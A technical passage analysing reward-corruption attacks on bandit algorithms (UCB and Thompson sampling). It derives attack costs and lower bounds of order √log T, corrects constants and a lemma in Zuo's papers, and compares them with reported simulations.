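The constant in front of σ is about 7.6 for θ = 1.1 and 5.8 for θ = e, with a minimum of about 4.9 at θ = √e ≈ 1.65. These constants apply at horizons far longer than any real game, so they're a weak guide to choosing θ in practice.

An attacker could also raise the margin by revising a guess at the horizon. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) sketches this for linear bandits, where each arm's mean reward is a linear function of known features. The attacker starts with an attack designed for a guessed horizon T₀. If the game runs past that horizon, the attacker squares the guess, recalculates the attack from all the data so far, and continues, so the successive horizons are T₀, T₀², T₀⁴ and so on. The paper presents the idea as promising and leaves the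 full proof to later work.

Each new guess squares T, which multiplies √log T by √2, so on plain UCB the margin for a single pull would also rise by a factor of √2. The number of guesses needed to reach round T is about log₂(log T / log T₀), which again grows like log log T. The main difference is that this attacker revises the plan based on the round number, while Zuo's attacker uses the number of pulls.

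### The price of not knowing the horizon

Zuo's lower bound of order √log T applies even to attackers who know T, while the attack works for every T. Zuo therefore cautiously suggests that the log log T factor comes from not knowing the horizon. The calculation above shows that not knowing the horizon multiplies the attack cost by at most √(log log T).

Not knowing the horizon must add some cost, at least in the noise-free game. By the known-horizon calculation, keeping UCB from pulling an arm again until round t after n pulls costs nΔ + 3σ√(n log t). An attacker who knows T can limit the arm to one pull. An attacker who doesn't know T can't prevent the number of pulls from growing without limit, because any finite margin is eventually too small. When UCB makes pull n + 1 in round t, the cost is already at least 3σ√n · √log t. Since n grows without limit, no constant multiple of √log T can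 cover the cost for every horizon. This argument assumes that the attacker only lowers the non-target arm's rewards, and it is not a proof for noisy rewards.

No later paper seems to have tightened the hidden factor. Zeng and colleagues still cite Zuo's attack as near-optimal in their 2026 paper, but the attacker they study knows T and acts only before the learner starts. The simplest attack in their 2025 paper also requires T, because the attacker waits until an arm has been pulled log T / δ₀² times before adding fake records.

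## Attacking Thompson sampling, and what simulations of both attacks show

Unlike UCB, Thompson sampling has no exploration bonus that grows while an arm goes unpulled. But its draws are random, so a suppressed arm always has some chance of producing the largest draw in each of the T rounds. To keep the arm from being pulled, the attacker has to push that chance below 1/T per round. For Gaussian draws, this again takes a margin of order √log T.

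Zuo turned this into an attack and knew of no earlier work that explicitly studied attacks on Thompson sampling. Jun and colleagues' oracle attack works against any learner with logarithmic regret, but the attacker must know the true means.

### How large a margin random draws require

Suppose the learner has pulled the target many times and another arm once, and the attacker has left that arm's average at a margin g below the target's. The target's draws hardly vary. The other arm's draw has standard deviation 1, so the arm wins a round only if a standard normal variable exceeds g. For large g, the chance of this is about

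exp(−g²/2) / (g√(2π)).

| Margin g | Chance of winning a round | Average wait for a win, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 741 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 million |
| 5.26 | 7 in 100 million | 14 million |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion |

The chance depends mainly on the exponential. Setting exp(−g²/2) equal to 1/T gives g = √(2 log T), which is 5.26 for a million rounds and 7.43 for a trillion. Dividing by g√(2π) makes the chance per round smaller than 1/T, so at a margin of 5.26 the learner has only about a 7% chance of pulling the arm again within a million rounds.

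If the arm is pulled a second time, the attacker can typically renew the attack with a smaller change. After two pulls, the arm's draws have variance 1/2, so a margin of 3.72 gives the same protection as 5.26 did after one. With a gap of 1, the first change is 6.26, and renewing the attack after a typical second reward takes about 3.2 more. Starting with a margin of 5 reduces the first change by only 0.26 but raises the chance of a second pull to 25%.

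In general, after n pulls the draws have standard deviation 1/√n, and the attacker needs a margin of √(2 log T / n). The cost is therefore

n · (Δ + √(2 log T / n)) = nΔ + √(2n log T).

This is the UCB formula with √2 in place of 3σ, so for the attacker, Thompson sampling behaves roughly like UCB with a noise scale of √2/3, or about 0.47. A fixed margin g again leads to a cost of order log T, because the learner pulls the arm about 2 log T / g² times. At g = 1, that is at most about 28 pulls in a million rounds, compared with 124 for UCB with σ = 1.

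A proof that cheap attacks fail needs the opposite estimate, a guarantee that the suppressed arm wins at least so often. Zuo takes one from a mathematical handbook and prints it as

√(2/π) · exp(−g²/2) / (g + √(g² + 2)).

This is slightly too large. At g = 1 it gives 0.177, but the true probability is 0.159. The handbook's inequality concerns the integral of exp(−x²), and converting it to a standard normal variable turns the 2 under the root into a 4. With that change, the bound holds, and for large g the two versions are almost equal.

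### Zuo's attack

The attack has the same form as Zuo's attack on UCB, with a different margin. After each pull of a non-target arm a, the attacker brings the arm's post-attack average down to

(target's average) − 2β(N_K) − 4·exp(Nₐ) − √(8L), where L = log(π²K/(3δ)).

The term 4·exp(Nₐ) replaces 3σ·exp(Nₐ). The last term is new and stays constant during the game. It covers unusually lucky draws, and it is larger when the attacker wants a smaller failure probability δ. The attacker needs only the averages and pull counts, so it doesn't need to see the learner's draws.

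With two arms and δ = 0.05, L is about 4.88 and the last term is about 6.25, which already exceeds the 5.26 needed for a million rounds. With a margin of only 6.25, the chance of another pull in a million rounds would be about 1 in 5,000. The attack is therefore much more cautious than a game of ordinary length requires, partly because its guarantee covers every horizon.

Zuo suggests that the exponential term may be a general principle for attacks. It works on both learners because an arm with N pulls at margin g stays unpulled until log t is of order N·g². But an exponential margin would have no effect on the exploratory pulls of ε-greedy.

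### Bounding every draw at once

The proof for UCB needed one statement about the noise, the concentration event. Thompson sampling adds randomness of its own, so Zuo needs a second event that covers the draws. Define

ζ(t) = √(2 log(π²Kt²/(3δ))).

The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's draw in every round t lies within ζ(t)/√N of the arm's average, where N is how many times the arm has been pulled by then.

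The draw has standard deviation 1/√N, so it strays further than this only if a standard normal variable exceeds ζ(t) in absolute value. The Gaussian tail bound puts the probability of that below

2·exp(−ζ(t)²/2) = 6δ/(π²Kt²).

As in the concentration event, these probabilities add up to δ, here over all arms and rounds, so the statement holds at every horizon.

The width is larger than any single horizon requires because it has to cover all of them. With two arms and δ = 0.05, ζ is 8.06 at round 1,000,000. An attacker who knows the game ends at that round and accepts a 5% chance of another pull needs a margin of only about 5.33 against a target that has already been pulled many times.

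Zuo prints the lemma's deviation as ζ(t)/N, without the square root, and the lemma is false in that form. At round 10,000, draws for a target arm with nearly 10,000 pulls have standard deviation 0.01, but ζ/N is about 0.0007, so roughly 95% of draws would fall outside the bound. Zeng and colleagues state and prove the version with √N in their 2025 paper, and the 2026 paper uses it too.

The error does not affect the attack, because Zuo's next step uses only the weaker fact that every draw lies within ζ(t) of its average. That fact follows from the correct version, since N is at least 1.

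### Pull count and cost

The bound on the pull count has the same structure as the one for UCB. Let m = ⌈½ log log t⌉, and suppose the learner pulls arm a for the m-th time in round t₀. Counting the current pull, as the proof does, exp(m) is at least √log t, so the attacker has now pushed the arm at least

2β(N_K) + 4√log t + √(8L)

below the target's average. Now consider a later round t₁, no later than t, in which the learner might pull the arm again.

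The arm's draw is at most its average plus ζ(t₁), and the target's draw is at least its current average minus ζ(t₁). The target's average has fallen by no more than 2β(N_K) since t₀. For the arm to win, 2ζ(t₁) would therefore have to exceed 4√log t + √(8L). But

2ζ(t₁) = 2√(2L + 4 log t₁) ≤ √(8L) + 4√log t₁,

because the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. The arm can't win, so it gets at most m pulls by round t. This inequality also explains the constants in the attack: the margin has to cover one lucky draw for the arm and one unlucky draw for the target in the same round. As with UCB, the algorithm counts only earlier pulls, and on that count the bound should be one pull higher.

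The step from pulls to cost is the same as for UCB. With the algorithm's constants, the cost on one arm is at most

Nₐ · (Δₐ⁺ + 4β(Nₐ) + 4e√log T + √(8L)).

Zuo's theorem follows by adding up the arms. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every T, the learner pulls each non-target arm O(log log T) times and the attack costs

Ô(K√log T + Σₐ Δₐ⁺ + K(σ + 1)√L).

The failure probability is 2δ because the proof relies on two events, one for the rewards and one for the draws.

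The printed cost proof uses different constants. It has 2.9 and 2√L where the algorithm has 4 and √(8L), and it drops the factor e that the corresponding proof for UCB keeps. Zuo doesn't explain the smaller constants, but there is a natural way to get them. The difference between the two arms' draws is itself Gaussian, with variance 1/Nₐ + 1/N_K, which is at most 2. Bounding this difference directly requires a margin of only

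√2·ζ(t) ≤ 2√L + 2.83√log t.

So an attack with the smaller constants would also work. Whichever constants we use, the cost has the same order of growth.

Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed margin. To keep an arm with N pulls from being pulled before a given round, they multiply the bound ζ at that round by 1/√N + 1/√N_K, where N_K is the target's pull count. The second term shrinks as the target is pulled more, so the attacker can use a margin little more than half the usual size if the learner first tries the other arm late. With two arms, δ = 0.05, a million rounds and one pull of the other arm, the ζ part of the margin is about 16.1 if the target also has one pull, and it approaches 8.1 as the target's count grows.

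### Why σ appears for UCB and not here

UCB's exploration bonus is proportional to the noise scale σ, so the attacker's margin must be too. Gaussian Thompson sampling draws its samples with variance 1/N regardless of the noise, so the attacker needs a margin of √(2 log T), which does not depend on σ.

For clicks, with σ = 1/2, the margins for a single pull over a million rounds are close: 5.58 for UCB and 5.26 for Thompson sampling. If the rewards had a noise scale of 50 instead, UCB would require a margin of about 558, while Thompson sampling would still require 5.26. Thompson sampling's margin stays small because its draws are far too narrow for the noise, which also affects its regret without an attack. Draws matched to the noise would have a variance of σ²/N, and the attacker would then need a margin of σ√(2 log T). So the margin doesn't depend on σ in this version, but that isn't true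 of Thompson sampling in general.

The noise still affects the cost through the allowance for sampling error, 2β(N_K), which is proportional to σ. This part of the cost is the σ√L term in the theorem, and it doesn't grow with T.

The same difference appears when the attacker adds fake records before the learner starts. If the attacker places the target's average reward ρ above the lowest possible reward, then according to Zeng and colleagues (2026), suppressing one competitor takes about 9σ² log T / ρ² records against UCB and 2 log(π²KT²/(3δ)) / ρ² against Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling figure approaches 4 log T / ρ² for large T and doesn't depend on σ.

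### Zuo's simulations

Zuo tested both attacks on two arms with Gaussian rewards. The target arm had mean 0 and the other arm had mean μ, so μ is the gap. Both arms had noise scale σ, and every game lasted a million rounds. For comparison, Zuo ran the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues against UCB. The table gives the average costs next to predictions that are not in the paper.

| σ | μ | 2018 attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Predicted | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling | Predicted |
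|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
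| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 26.7 | 26.8 |

At σ = μ = 1, the cost of the new attack on UCB is about a fifteenth that of the 2018 attack. In every trial of the new attacks, the learner pulled the non-target arm at most twice. The costs also reflect the difference in pull counts, because a larger gap increases the attack cost at every pull. Raising μ from 1 to 2 at σ = 1 adds 118.6 to the cost of the 2018 attack and only 0.9 to the cost of the new attack on either learner.

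The comparison understates how well the 2018 attack can do, because the attack was evidently run with a small margin. Zuo doesn't report the margin, but the attack's costs are close to 9 log T · (μ + σ), the noise-free formula's value for a fixed margin of σ. Jun and colleagues had already recommended a much larger margin for an attacker who knows the horizon. At σ = μ = 1, their attack with a margin suited to a million rounds would cost about 18 without the allowance for sampling error, and about 30 with the allowance at its widest. Most of the saving in the table therefore comes from the larger margin. Zuo's contribution is to get this saving without knowing T.

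### What the formulas predict

The predictions assume that the attacker changes a single reward, at a moment when the target has also been pulled once. Zuo doesn't state the failure probability, so they assume δ = 0.05. For UCB, with pulls counted as in the proof, the cost is then

μ + 2β(1) + 3eσ = μ + 14.40σ.

For Thompson sampling it is

μ + 2β(1) + 2.9e + 2√L = μ + 6.25σ + 12.30.

The second formula uses the constants from the cost proof, and the simulations seem to have used them too. At σ = μ = 1, these constants give 19.5, and Zuo reports 19.7. The constants 4 and √8 from the algorithm would give 24.4 with the proof's count of pulls and 17.5 with the algorithm's count.

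The largest errors, of up to 1.4, occur at σ = 2. Errors of this size are plausible because the cost of a single change depends on two random rewards and has a standard deviation of √2·σ, or 2.8. Zuo reports standard deviations within 1.0. If the one-change picture is right, these must be for averages over trials. The paper gives the number of trials as 10 in one place and 20 in another. The errors for UCB at σ = 0.1 are small in absolute terms but too large to be chance, so the simulation probably differs from the one-change picture in some way.

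Zuo points out that the cost rises faster with σ for UCB than for Thompson sampling, as the table shows. Attacking UCB costs less than attacking Thompson sampling at σ = 1 and more at σ = 2, and the two formulas cross at σ ≈ 1.5. But this crossing point reflects the attacks more than the learners. For an attacker who knew the horizon and ignored sampling error, Thompson sampling would have the lower attack cost whenever σ exceeds 0.47. At σ = μ = 1, that attacker's cost would be 6.26 for Thompson sampling and 12.15 for UCB. Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling costs about three times this minimum, while the attack on UCB costs about 1.3 times the minimum for UCB.

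### What a single horizon can't show

Zuo writes that the results fit the theoretical bounds nicely. They do fit in how the attack cost varies with σ and μ, but they don't show how it grows with T, because every game lasted a million rounds. At that horizon √log T is 3.7, and multiplying it by a suitable constant would match any of these costs.

Running the same attacks at a few other horizons wouldn't help much either, since neither prediction contains T. After the attacker's first change, the next pull comes too late to observe. For UCB at σ = 1, it typically comes after about ten billion rounds. For Thompson sampling at σ = 1, the first margin is about 18.5, and the average wait is more than 10⁷⁰ rounds. Simulations of a thousand rounds and a billion rounds should therefore give nearly the same cost. To see the cost grow with T, we would need much smaller starting margins, so that several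 pulls occur within one simulation.

Zeng and colleagues did vary the horizon in 2026, but for their fake-record attack on a fixed reward scale. They used film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, and targeted a film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked. After the attack, Thompson sampling recommended this film in every round. In a companion experiment with the target close to the bottom of the scale, the number of fake records approached the predicted value as T grew, and about two thirds of them went to the target. This supports the Gaussian-tail calculation for Thompson sampling across a range of horizons. However, the predicted cost in this setting grows roughly like T^(2/3), so the experiment doesn't test the √log T rate for unbounded rewards.

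## The lower bound for UCB

Simulations can show that an attack works, but they can't show that every lower-cost attack fails. Jun and colleagues had no proof of this in 2018 and left lower bounds on attack cost for future work. Zuo proved a lower bound for UCB by analyzing the last round in which UCB pulls the target arm.

### The theorem

The setting has two arms with Gaussian rewards of the same noise scale σ. Arm 1 is better, arm 2 is the target, and Δ = μ₁ − μ₂. Zuo's theorem holds for every horizon T above some unspecified constant:

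If the attacker spends less than Δ + 0.22σ√log T − 1, then with probability 0.9 UCB pulls arm 1 more than T/26 times.

In a successful attack, the fraction of rounds in which UCB pulls arm 1 tends to zero as T grows, so it is less than 1/26 once T is large enough. An attacker who spends less than the bound therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.1.

The theorem does not restrict the attacker's method. The attacker may know the true means and the horizon, raise or lower the rewards of either arm, and make all the changes at once or spread them out.

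### The last pull of the target

Suppose UCB pulls arm 1 at most T/26 times, and let t be the last round in which it pulls the target. Let N₁ and N₂ be the two arms' pull counts just before round t, and let C₁ and C₂ be the total absolute change the attacker has made to each arm's rewards by then. UCB pulls arm 1 in every later round, so t is at least 25T/26 and log t is almost log T. The target already has at least about 25 times as many pulls as arm 1, so its exploration bonus is small compared with arm 1's.

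UCB chose the target in round t, so the target's average plus bonus was at least as high as arm 1's:

(average of arm 2) + 3σ√(log t / N₂) ≥ (average of arm 1) + 3σ√(log t / N₁).

These are post-attack averages. Each differs from the pre-attack average by at most the arm's attack cost divided by its pulls. On the concentration event, which has probability at least 0.9 when δ = 0.1, each pre-attack average is within β of the true mean. The target's average is therefore at most μ₂ + β(N₂) + C₂/N₂, and arm 1's is at least μ₁ − β(N₁) − C₁/N₁. Substituting both and rearranging gives

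C₁/N₁ + C₂/N₂ ≥ Δ + 3σ√log t · (1/√N₁ − 1/√N₂) − β(N₁) − β(N₂).

Raising the target's rewards doesn't help because a change to the target is divided by N₂ on the left side, so it counts for at most about a twenty-fifth as much as the same change to arm 1. Replacing N₂ with the smaller N₁ gives (C₁ + C₂)/N₁, which can only make the left side larger.

On the right, the terms β(N₁) and β(N₂) shrink roughly like the bonuses do. If arm 1's bonus outweighs them and the target's bonus, what remains is at least cσ√(log t / N₁) for some positive constant c. Multiplying by N₁ then gives

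cost ≥ N₁Δ + cσ√(N₁ log t).

This has the same form as the noise-free cost of silencing an arm after n pulls, nΔ + 3σ√(n log T), but its constant is smaller. UCB pulls every arm once at the start, so N₁ is at least 1. Both terms grow with N₁, so the cost is at least Δ + cσ√(log t).

Zuo gives c = 0.22. The −1 in the theorem presumably covers the step from log t to log T, where the proof uses only t > T/2. With σ = 1 and a million rounds, that step requires subtracting only about 0.02, so 1 is much more than needed. Subtracting 1 also makes the theorem depend on the units of the rewards. For instance, with σ = 1/2 and Δ = 0.01, the stated bound is negative until T reaches about 10³⁵.

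### Checking the constant

The value 0.22 is 2.8 − 2.58, in units of σ√(log T / N₁), where 2.8 is the difference between the two bonuses and 2.58 is the allowance for sampling error.

The second number is correct. If N₁ is a fixed fraction of T, the logarithm inside β(N₁) is about 2 log T, so β(N₁) is about 2σ√(log T / N₁). Zuo bounds β(N₂) by 0.29β(N₁), so β(N₁) + β(N₂) is at most 1.29β(N₁), or about 2.58σ√(log T / N₁).

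The first number should be 2.4, not 2.8. When N₁ is below N₂/25, the target's bonus is less than 0.2 times arm 1's bonus. Arm 1's bonus is 3 in these units, so the target's is at most 0.6 and the difference is at least 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The printed 2.8 equals 3 − 0.2, which suggests Zuo forgot to multiply 0.2 by 3. With the correct number, the remainder is 2.4 − 2.58 = −0.18, and the step fails when N₁ is near T/26.

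A stricter limit on arm 1's share repairs it. The following calculation is not in Zuo's paper. Let r = √(N₁/N₂), and keep only the leading terms for N₁ of order T. The bonus difference is 3(1 − r) and the sampling error is 2(1 + r), so the remainder is

3(1 − r) − 2(1 + r) = 1 − 5r.

When N₁/N₂ is 1/25, r is 0.2 and the remainder is zero. The remainder rises to 0.22, the printed constant, when the ratio is 1/41, and to 0.5 when it is 1/100. Replacing T/26 with T/101 in the theorem therefore gives a bound with a constant of about 0.5. This change makes no difference to a successful attack, which has to push arm 1's share below any fixed fraction.

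The first version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), avoids the problem by limiting arm 1 to T/C pulls for an unspecified constant C. Its proof uses 2.99 for the bonus difference and 1.01β(N₁) for the sampling error, which leaves 0.97 to leading order, and Zuo claims only 0.5. The 2.99 requires the target's bonus to be at most 1/300 of arm 1's, so C must be about 90,000. This threshold is very weak, but it is enough for a statement about orders of growth.

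The theorem with T/26 also holds if its unspecified minimum horizon may depend on Δ and σ, although the printed proof doesn't establish it. The step fails only when N₁ is a sizeable fraction of T, and the term N₁Δ, which the final bound reduces to Δ, is then very large. For example, with σ = Δ = 1 and a million rounds, N₁ = T/26 is about 38,000 pulls. The corrected inequality then gives a lower bound on the cost of about 38,000 − 130, far above the 0.82 that the theorem claims. The same is true for any fixed Δ and σ when the horizon is long enough.

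### A sharper constant

The proof combines two worst cases that can't occur together. It assumes the sampling error is as large as possible relative to the bonus, which requires N₁ to be of order T, but then sets N₁ = 1. After one pull, the sampling error doesn't grow with T. With two arms and δ = 0.1, β(1) is 2.89σ at every horizon, while arm 1's bonus is 3σ√log t.

We can instead evaluate the last-pull inequality separately for each N₁. The table shows the results for a million rounds with σ = Δ = 1 and t ≈ T, alongside the noise-free cost of preventing further pulls of the arm after the first N₁.

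| Pulls of arm 1 | Least possible cost on the concentration event | Noise-free cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 12.15 |
| 10 | 32 | 45 |
| 100 | 158 | 211 |
| 1,000 | 1,144 | 1,353 |

The minimum is at one pull. So for large T, an attacker who keeps arm 1 to T/26 pulls or fewer must, with probability at least 0.9, spend at least about

Δ + 3σ√log T − 2.9σ.

The constant in front of σ√log T is therefore 3, not 0.22, and no proof could raise it further. The first version of Zuo's paper sketches the one-pull attack for a known horizon and adds a constant multiple of σ to the margin so that the attack succeeds with high probability despite the noise. For two arms, the attack costs Δ + 3σ√log T plus another constant multiple of σ, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by an amount that doesn't grow with T. Most of that difference is due to chance, because an unusually low first reward from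 arm 1 reduces the attack's cost.

### When the attacker only wants linear regret

Zuo's theorem applies to attacks that keep the better arm almost unused, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who wants only linear regret. The last-pull inequality can be extended to this easier goal, although the extension is not in the paper.

Suppose UCB pulls the inferior arm in at least a tenth of the rounds, and again let t be the round of its last pull. Then t is at least T/10, so log t is close to log T. If N₁ is below N₂/100, the earlier derivation applies and the cost is at least of order √log T. Otherwise, both arms have been pulled a number of times proportional to T. Their bonuses and sampling errors are then close to zero, so the attacker must have closed nearly the whole gap Δ by altering rewards, at a cost proportional to T.

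An attacker who faces UCB with two arms and unbounded rewards therefore saves nothing in order of growth by aiming only for linear regret.

### More than two arms

The upper bound for Zuo's attack is proportional to the number of arms K, but the lower-bound theorem covers only two arms. Zuo writes that the theorem generalizes to more arms, and adds in the first version that this needs only "more cumbersome notations". Neither version includes a proof or shows how the lower bound would depend on K.

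The possible obstacle is that a single boost to the target improves its position against every competitor at once. A short calculation shows that the boost doesn't save enough. In the last round in which UCB pulls the target, arm K, its index must be at least as high as that of every other arm a. The two-arm derivation, applied to each pair separately, gives

Cₐ + (Nₐ/N_K) · C_K ≥ NₐΔₐ + cσ√(Nₐ log t).

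When these inequalities are summed over several arms, the coefficient of C_K is the arms' total pull count divided by N_K. In a successful attack this coefficient is far below 1, so the left side is still at most the total attack cost. If m arms are at least as good as the target, their gaps are nonnegative, and the total cost is at least of order mσ√log T plus the sum of their gaps.

Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of addition to prove a bound for attacks that insert fake records on a fixed reward scale. They also look at the last round in which UCB picks the target. No arm's average can lie below the bottom of the scale, so if the target's index is ρ above the bottom, every competitor's bonus must be at most ρ. Each competitor then needs at least 9σ² log t / ρ² records, genuine or fake, and adding over the K − 1 competitors introduces the factor K. They measure cost by the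 number of records, so the result doesn't transfer to Zuo's setting, but it shows that the argument works for many arms.

In Zuo's setting the relevant number is m, which may be much smaller than K. Suppose the target is the second-best of ten arms. An attacker who knows this can suppress the best arm and leave the other eight alone, because UCB pulls each of them only about 9σ² log T / d² times, where d is how far the arm's mean is below the target's. Zuo's attacker doesn't know the means and pushes all nine non-target arms far down. The lower bound therefore matches the factor K in the upper bound only when most of the arms are at least as good as the target.

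### Other exploration bonuses

The 3 in 3σ√log T is the constant in UCB's exploration bonus. The general family of rules in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi has a parameter α, and for sub-Gaussian rewards the bonus is

σ√(2α log t / N).

The 3σ used so far corresponds to α = 4.5. For other values of α, the minimum cost with two arms and a known horizon is Δ + σ√(2α log T), up to a constant multiple of σ.

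Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove their regret bound for α > 2, which makes the bonus constant larger than 2σ. The sampling error's constant is also 2σ when an arm's number of pulls is proportional to T, so the version of the proof with a fixed constant c has very little margin when α is close to 2. At α = 2.1, the remainder is positive only if arm 1 has fewer than about 1/6,700 of the target's pulls. The order of growth is unaffected because the minimum-cost attacks leave arm 1 with only a few pulls.

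A learner could raise the attack cost by using a larger bonus, but would lose more reward when nobody attacks. Quadrupling α doubles the bonus and so doubles the leading term of the attack cost. It also quadruples 8ασ² log T / Δ, the main term of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound on the regret without an attack for two arms.

### Known and unknown horizons

The lower bound holds even if the attacker knows T, although Zuo's attack doesn't require this knowledge. The noise-free calculation for the anytime attack suggested that not knowing T must increase the attack cost, but it assumed that the attacker only lowers the better arm's rewards. The last-pull inequality holds without that restriction and allows for noise. This argument is also not in the paper.

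Suppose an anytime attack on two arms succeeded and kept its cost below M√log T at every horizon T, for some fixed M. If UCB permanently stopped pulling arm 1 after n pulls, C₁ would stay fixed, and C₂/N₂ would shrink towards zero because UCB would keep pulling the target. The left side of the inequality would stay bounded, while the right side would grow like 3σ√(log t / n). So UCB must keep pulling arm 1, and N₁ grows without limit. But once arm 1 has less than a hundredth of the target's pulls, the cost is at least about 0.5σ√(N₁ log t), and this bound eventually exceeds M√log T.

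On the concentration event, no anytime attack on UCB can keep its cost within a fixed multiple of √log T. The argument doesn't show how much larger the cost must be, because it gives no rate at which N₁ must grow.

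## The lower bound for Thompson sampling

The proof of the lower bound for UCB uses a single round in which UCB pulls the target, because the target's index must then be at least as high as arm 1's. We can infer much less from a pull by Thompson sampling, because the target may have had the larger draw by luck.

Repeating the last-pull comparison shows the problem. With high probability, every draw in round t lies within ζ(t)/√N of its arm's average, so a pull of the target implies only that

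C₁/N₁ + C₂/N₂ ≥ Δ − ζ(t) · (1/√N₁ + 1/√N₂) − β(N₁) − β(N₂).

For Thompson sampling, the uncertainty about arm 1's draw lowers the right side, whereas for UCB the bonus of a rarely pulled arm 1 raised it. With two arms and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 8 at round 1,000,000. If arm 1 has one pull, the right side is therefore negative for any gap below 8, and the inequality holds even if the attacker has not changed any rewards. Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a last-pull argument to prove their lower bound for UCB, but they give only an attack for Thompson sampling.

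Zuo instead counts pulls over many rounds. Thompson sampling draws a new sample for the suppressed arm in every round, and if the attack is too small, some of those samples are the highest and the arm is pulled. Each of these pulls adds a genuine reward to the arm's average, which dilutes the effect of the attack.

### The theorem and its two phases

Zuo's theorem has the same two-arm setting as the UCB bound and again holds for all sufficiently large T:

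If the attacker spends at most Δ + 0.1√log T, then with probability 0.81 Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 more than T/10 times.

The proof starts with the chance that arm 1 wins a single round. Suppose arm 1 has fewer pulls than the target. A total change of C then has the most effect on arm 1's average, which it can lower by C/N₁. Ignoring noise in the rewards, arm 1 trails the target by at most C/N₁ − Δ. Dividing by 1/√N₁, the standard deviation of arm 1's draw, gives the normalised margin

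g = C/√N₁ − Δ√N₁.

Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with at least the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds g, or with probability at least 1/2 if g is negative. When arm 1's mean is below the target's, variation in the target's draw can only raise the chance that arm 1 is pulled. Zuo uses the simpler and slightly larger margin (C − Δ)/√N₁, which is 0.1√(log T / N₁) for the budget in the theorem.

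Between rounds T/5 and T/2, arm 1 may have only one pull, so the margin may be as large as 0.1√log T. By the Gaussian tail, the chance of exceeding this margin is roughly T^(−0.005), up to a factor of order 1/√log T. Zuo uses the weaker bound T^(−0.1). At a million rounds, the margin is 0.37, the chance is 0.36 and T^(−0.1) is 0.25. Over these 0.3T rounds, arm 1 collects at least 0.3T^0.9 pulls in expectation, and for large T it collects at least T^0.8 with probability 0.9. At a million rounds, these are about 75,000 and 63,000 pulls.

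From round T/2 on, the same total change is spread over at least T^0.8 rewards. The normalised margin is at most 0.1√log T / T^0.4, or 0.0015 for a million rounds, so arm 1 wins almost half the rounds even on this pessimistic estimate. Zuo uses a 0.4 chance of winning each round, which gives T/5 expected pulls, and concludes that arm 1 gets at least T/10 pulls with probability 0.9. Multiplying the two 0.9 probabilities gives 0.81. If arm 1 has more pulls than the target at any point after round T/5, it already has the T/10 pulls the proof needs.

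### How quickly an attack collapses

The dilution is faster than these bounds suggest. Suppose Δ = 1, T is one million, and the attacker uses its entire budget of Δ + √log T, about 4.72, on arm 1's first reward. The table assumes that later rewards equal their means and that the target already has many pulls.

| Pulls of arm 1 so far | Normalised margin | Chance of winning a round | Average wait, in rounds |
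|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | 0.0001 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.027 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 5 | −0.13 | 0.55 | 2 |

The attack suppresses arm 1 for about ten thousand rounds and then fails within about fifty more. After the fifth pull of arm 1, its average reward exceeds the target arm's, and the difference approaches the true gap as more genuine rewards arrive. An attacker can prevent this failure only by adding more corruption after the second pull.

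### The missing noise term

The proof of Zuo's lemma on the chance of winning a round has a gap. It replaces the difference between the two pre-attack averages with the difference between the true means, without allowing for sampling error. But after one pull, arm 1's pre-attack average is a single random reward. With σ = 1 and a million rounds, a first reward 0.3 below its mean lowers the chance below T^(−0.1) if the attacker has spent the whole budget on that reward. A first reward at least that low occurs in about 38% of games.

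The theorem still holds, but the proof needs a bound on the averages that holds simultaneously for every number of pulls. The correction below is not in Zuo's paper. In the normalised margin, any sampling error is multiplied by √N₁, so the proof depends on how fast that product can grow.

The width β from the concentration event is too large for this purpose, at least with Zuo's simplified margin. The product √n · β(n) is about 2σ√log n, which is about 1.8σ√log T when arm 1 has T^0.8 pulls. For σ = 1, that is about 18 times the 0.1√log T in the theorem.

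A narrower bound comes from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. With probability at least 1 − α, the average of n rewards stays within

1.7σ√( (log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / n )

of its mean for all n simultaneously. Multiplying by √N₁ and adding the same allowance for the target, which has more pulls, increases the normalised margin by at most

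3.4σ√( log log(2T) + 0.72 log(10.4/α) ).

The lower bound is of order σ√(log log T). With σ = 1 and α = 0.025 for each arm, it rises only from 9.0 at a million rounds to 9.4 at a trillion.

Adding h to a margin g multiplies the Gaussian tail by roughly exp(−gh − h²/2). Since g is of order √log T and h is of order √(log log T), the exponent is of order √(log T · log log T), which is small compared with log T. The noise therefore reduces the chance of a win by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of T. For large enough T, the chance is still above T^(−0.1), so the first phase still works.

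A uniform bound, one valid for all n, cannot avoid the log log term. *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) explains that its width must be at least of order √(log log n / n). This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running sum of independent rewards strays from its expected value infinitely often.

### Why the gap must stay in the formula

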